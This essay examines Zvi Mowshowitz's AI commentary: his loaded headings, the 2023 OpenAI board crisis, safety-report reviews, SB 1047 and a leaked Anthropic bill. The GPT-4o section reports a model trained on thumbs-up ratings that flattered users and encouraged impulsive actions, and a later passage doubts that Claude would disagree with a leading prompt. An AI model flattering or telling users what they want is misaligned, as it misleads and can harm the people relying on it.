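Readers pick up Mowshowitz's recurring headings more slowly than a catchphrase. He puts bills, hearings and lobbying under "The Quest for Sane Regulations" and statements of alarm under "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". A companion heading covers people who are "Not As Worried". Someone who has read the roundups for a year has seen these headings dozens of times, each time with new examples.

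Readers probably learn a way of sorting the news from his headings. A newspaper might treat a legislative hearing on chatbots and children as a story about parenting or consumer protection. Under his heading "The Quest for Sane Regulations", the hearing becomes a step towards sensible rules for AI or a distraction from them, and a regular reader may start to ask which before reading the details. This is a guess based on how the headings work, as nobody appears to have tested whether his readers sort stories this way elsewhere.

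The objection is that such headings build a conclusion into how the news is sorted. "Sane" implies that some regulation of AI would be sane, so the quest excludes anyone who wants none. "Mundane" can be just as loaded, because it ranks today's uses and harms below a catastrophe that may never come. An illustrator who has lost most of their work to image generators might not consider that harm mundane. The problem is worse in very long posts, where many people skim the contents list and see the heading without the argument.

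There are fair replies to this criticism. "Sane" can count against his own side, since a badly drafted safety bill wouldn't be sane either. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" is true whether or not they should be worried. The paired headings also give him a regular place for evidence and opinions he disagrees with, although "Not As Worried" still implies that worry is the norm. Neutral names are also hard to find. The LessWrong critic who disliked "notkilleveryoneism" kept saying "doomers", while admitting it was rude, because "AI safety" now seemed inaccurate.

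A plain heading such as "Policy" would hide his opinions, though they would still affect which stories he chose. A loaded heading is arguably more honest for regular readers, who know what he thinks, but people who see one of his phrases elsewhere may get the verdict without the pages of argument that came with it.

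## His part in arguments over lab conduct and regulation

Four disputes show how much Mowshowitz's longer posts contribute to arguments about what AI labs do and what governments should require of them. They concern OpenAI's board in 2023, the labs' safety reports, a California bill in 2024 and a draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026. People read him on all four, but only the dispute over the California bill offers good public evidence that he changed somebody's mind.

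### OpenAI's board

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board told Microsoft, the company's main partner, one minute beforehand and gave the public almost no explanation. By Monday, 505 of 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and threatening to leave for Microsoft. That day Mowshowitz published *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, which is mostly a list of what he could establish. He judged that the board had "massively botched" the removal. But he didn't think this was purely a fight between people who fear AI and people who want it sooner, and he saw "no villains" in the part of the story that mattered.

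Two days later, Mowshowitz (2023) argued in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that Altman had started a fight for control of the company. The board had six members: Altman, his ally Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In October, Toner had co-written an academic paper that rated Anthropic above OpenAI on some safety matters, and Altman had reprimanded her for it. Mowshowitz thought Altman was using the paper as a pretext to remove her. Without her, the board would have five members, and Altman and Brockman would need only one more vote to appoint directors who agreed with them. The other four members still had a majority, and Mowshowitz argued that their only option was to fire Altman.

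One reader objected that the four could instead have added directors of their own, taken Altman off the board but kept him as chief executive, or publicly backed Toner. Another replied that Altman would have tried again. The objection is a good one, since a majority large enough to fire a chief executive was presumably large enough to appoint a director. Gwern also made much the same argument as Mowshowitz, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his own blog the same day, so a later writer who describes the crisis as a struggle over board seats may not have got the idea from Mowshowitz.

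Later accounts mostly supported him on the board's motive for removing Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which blamed a loss of trust between Altman and the board and ruled out worries about product safety or the pace of development as causes. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Mowshowitz said his assessments were still "broadly accurate". That was fair about why the board had acted, but the firm's finding went against his view that Altman deserved to go. Two years later, in *OpenAI #16*, he drew on a long New Yorker investigation to call the review "mostly fake", partly because nobody had released a full report.

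Toner gave her side in May 2024, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). She said he had lied to other directors to push her off the board. She also thought the press had overplayed the row about her paper, which Mowshowitz had called a "smoking gun". In 2025 Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, though McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, took this as confirmation and added that anonymous sources had told him his account was "centrally true". He also pasted Hagey's article into Claude, asked whether the firing was justified, and reported that Claude agreed with him. A reader rightly doubted that a chatbot would ever say no to a prompt like that, but Hagey's reporting was strong enough without Claude's answer.

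Sutskever's testimony, made public in late 2025, fits the theory less well. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until departures from the board made a majority possible. Altman didn't start the conflict, though he may have started the final clash. Mowshowitz himself reported this testimony in *The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* and concluded that the firing was mostly about lying and management, and not about AI safety, "as I said at the time".

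Mowshowitz's first post listed as a known fact that the board felt Altman was moving too fast, without enough concern for safety. His second said the outside directors wanted a more cautious company. His later summaries leave most of this out, but witnesses have largely supported the later version. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

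Although Mowshowitz was right about the crisis, his theory can't have affected the outcome, because OpenAI had agreed in principle to take Altman back the night before he published it. Readers used his posts to follow events, and one called the first post more informative than anything they had read in the media. There is no sign that a director, an employee or an investor acted on the posts.

### The labs' safety reports

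Mowshowitz is more likely to change something when he reviews a lab's account of its own testing, because the people who wrote it can read his review and do better next time. The two best-known examples involve OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday. It had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so outsiders had little to review until the company explained what had happened.

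OpenAI gave its full explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to like agreement. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The company had no test for flattery before launch. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the other tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update, so OpenAI released it.

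Mowshowitz had called OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin". He thanked the company for its later explanation but attacked the process it described. He wanted the expert testers to have a veto, and he wanted OpenAI to test for every kind of behaviour that its published rules for its models discourage. He complained that OpenAI tests for particular failures rather than for worrying behaviour in general, so a new test for flattery will miss the next problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop training on thumbs-up ratings, which had helped cause the flattery.

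OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block a release, and Mowshowitz recognised this as a form of the veto he wanted. But the promise was in the document he was reviewing, so his review can't have produced it, though earlier complaints may have helped. Willison (2025) had also criticised OpenAI's first explanation, as "relatively thin", and was delighted with the second. OpenAI credited users' feedback and its own monitoring for the rollback, and named neither man. Mowshowitz was one of many people complaining, and it's hard to believe the company would have kept the update if he had said nothing.

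A year later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a 232-page system card. Mowshowitz covered its first six sections in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* but saved the section on model welfare, which concerns whether a model has interests that people ought to protect, for a separate post. He wrote that some things had "clearly" gone "seriously wrong" there, in ways they hadn't with earlier Claude models, and he wanted to investigate why. Anthropic had described the model as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". They could both be right, since a model can behave well towards its users even if something in its training was bad for it.

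The welfare post was due next, but Mowshowitz first published *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review of the model's abilities in which he called it the most intelligent yet in its class. He explained that he was "having some good conversations" about the welfare post and that it needed another day. He didn't say with whom. If he was talking to Anthropic's staff, they took him seriously enough to discuss his criticism before it came out, which would be evidence that the company uses his work. The company would also have had a chance to soften the criticism before readers saw it. Newspapers give companies that chance too, but they normally tell readers so.

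Only Mowshowitz's own schedule demonstrably changed. A corrected system card, or a new test that a lab said it had added because of him, would be much better evidence of his influence.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of an early version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), said the bill would require developers of powerful AI models, and companies renting out the computing power to train them, to put safeguards in place against "critical harms". A new state body would oversee them.

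In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Mowshowitz began with reservations about the bill. He said he was generally against California "trying to act like it is the federal government", even in a good cause, though he understood why Wiener didn't want to wait for Congress. He also doubted that a state could control the biggest developers once AI became actively dangerous.

In late April 2024, many objections to SB 1047 spread across X and Substack, and Mowshowitz answered them in two articles. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) replied to every objection he could find. He wrote a shorter magazine article, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, for people who would never read the long version. On 20 August, when the bill's text was close to final, he published *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), which has a short summary and a long account based on reading the whole bill. Reading it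 gave him an advantage, because most people arguing about a bill have read only other people's posts about it.

Mowshowitz thought many objections to the bill were misreadings. Some critics feared that a developer would be liable once ordinary harms, such as medical errors or phishing emails, added up to $500 million. He replied that the damage had to come from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, from an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, or from something of similar severity. Others said the bill would ban open models, which anyone can download, because it required developers to be able to shut their models down. He pointed out that the requirement didn't apply to copies outside the developer's control. Some also feared that developers could go to prison for a mistake on a form, and he answered that this almost never happens.

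His readers on LessWrong found weak points in these answers. The bill didn't define "severity", and a court might decide that any harm costing as much was equally severe. Prosecutions for mistakes on forms are rare, but an official who wants to punish somebody for other reasons can always bring one. And a model that only the richest companies could train in 2024 would get cheaper to train every year. All three objections are about what officials, courts and developers would do with the law later, which a careful reading of the bill can't settle. Open developers also still worried that, as Mowshowitz's own guide made clear, the original developer stayed responsible for the result if somebody spent less than $10 million modifying a model.

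The best evidence that Mowshowitz persuaded anyone is *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on Scott Alexander's widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander writes that he "started out skeptical" after seeing people on Twitter claim that the bill would ban open-source AI, or all AI. He credits Mowshowitz with looking more closely and finding a "pretty good bill" that opponents had misrepresented. This is a small effect, in which Alexander relied on Mowshowitz's reading and gave it as his reason for changing his position. Some of his readers presumably changed theirs too.

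Opponents were harder to persuade. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the bill an attack on open source and on AI innovation more broadly. Mowshowitz had an answer to the first charge, but the second depends on how much risk and paperwork a person will accept, and people who have read the whole bill can still disagree about that.

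Anthropic had a much clearer effect than Mowshowitz on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. The company sent a letter offering its support if the legislature amended the bill, and Mowshowitz reported that it prompted many of the final changes, some of which weakened the protections to meet objections. Anyone can see what the company obtained by comparing versions of the bill. Nobody has shown that Mowshowitz's posts changed a line of the text or a legislator's vote. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

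### Anthropic's draft federal bill

By October 2026 Mowshowitz was defending state AI laws against a proposed federal one. Anthropic had shared a draft AI bill with Congress, and it leaked. He covered the draft in two posts and returned to it on 27 October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He described it as a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, and said it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. His main objection was to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

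By his reasoning, a bill can contain several good provisions and still leave people less safe overall. Suppose a state can block the release of a dangerous model, and a federal law transfers that power to a federal agency but lets the agency use it only in extreme cases. Companies benefit from having one set of rules instead of fifty, and the country gets its first federal safeguard, but the release is less likely to be stopped than before.

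This is in slight tension with his first post on SB 1047, in which he disliked California acting like the federal government. The two positions are compatible if he wants a strong federal law and would keep the state laws until he gets one. A critic could say he supports whichever level of government is stricter at the moment. Both descriptions fit this evidence, and they may not differ much.

Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic more broadly, asking what sort of company it was. The draft bill was the last of his nine complaints. He thought its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI, while setting an enormously high bar for the federal government to do so. He also objected to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He complained too that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or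 stop, even if others didn't, whenever it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

Dario Amodei replied to Calvin on X. He agreed that some of the examples were mistakes but defended the strategy behind the rest, which he calls a "race to the top", the idea that a frontier company can raise standards for the whole industry by behaving responsibly. He listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53, a later Californian AI law, and adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

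If anyone got Amodei to make that concession, it was Calvin. Mowshowitz had covered Calvin's criticism, which may have brought it more readers, and he also reprinted the reply. He accepted that the items on Amodei's list had been big sacrifices for Anthropic, but thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases, "including in ways not obvious to the public". He didn't say what those considerations were, so readers have to take this on trust.

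### Is his framing fair?

Critics can fairly say that Mowshowitz reaches many of his verdicts in advance because he is pessimistic about AI. For example, after going through the fixes in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, he added that none of them would work on a superintelligence, and proposed trying "to die with slightly more dignity". To someone who thinks the existential risk is small, this is a strange response to a chatbot that flattered people for a few days. If he's right about the risk, it's reasonable to treat small failures as practice for large ones. But a lab can't do much to satisfy a reviewer who expects its methods to fail in the end, and readers who don't share that expectation have reason to discount his verdict.

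Mowshowitz openly acknowledges that judgments of Anthropic depend on the assumptions behind them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that the company looks great to someone who thinks its approach can solve the problems, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" to someone who thinks the problems go well beyond that. Readers with a different assumption can still use the facts in the post.

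He is less careful about motives. In November 2023 he admitted he did not know exactly what had happened at OpenAI, yet stated as fact that Altman had wanted full personal control of the company from the beginning. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, later complained about the "tawdry, extreme stuff" people would believe about Altman, and predicted history would find him "no more flawed than anyone". Mowshowitz answered that this was clearly inaccurate, given the testimony about lying. He also said he wouldn't swap Altman for a generic replacement executive, which is milder than most of what he writes about Altman.

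The charge that he goes easy on Anthropic has some support. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, and The New Yorker reported that the team got between one and two per cent, which OpenAI disputes. Mowshowitz was furious, and compared it to a broken promise that had once lost him a key friendship for years. When he reported Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to slow down, he set out Amodei's defence calmly and moved on. The cases differ, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in public while OpenAI, if the report is right, didn't deliver what it had promised. Still, people who relied on either promise lost something, and his tone differed more than the facts justify. However, he called Anthropic's safety culture "still inadequate" in the same post, and he judged its bill harshly.

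Opponents of regulation have the strongest grounds for complaining that Mowshowitz was unfair. He presented the argument over SB 1047 largely as a matter of people misreading the bill, which made it easy for supporters to dismiss opponents who had read it and distrusted the officials who would enforce it. He did take some criticism of the text seriously. He pointed out a problem with how an early version treated modified models, and he called many of the later amendments strict improvements, conceding that the earlier text needed them.

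Mowshowitz does not always side against the people he distrusts. He found The New Yorker's harsh article on Altman mostly fair, but complained that some of its framing was "more of a gotcha than I would like". He also thought Altman was telling the truth in the old quarrel with Musk over OpenAI's early years.
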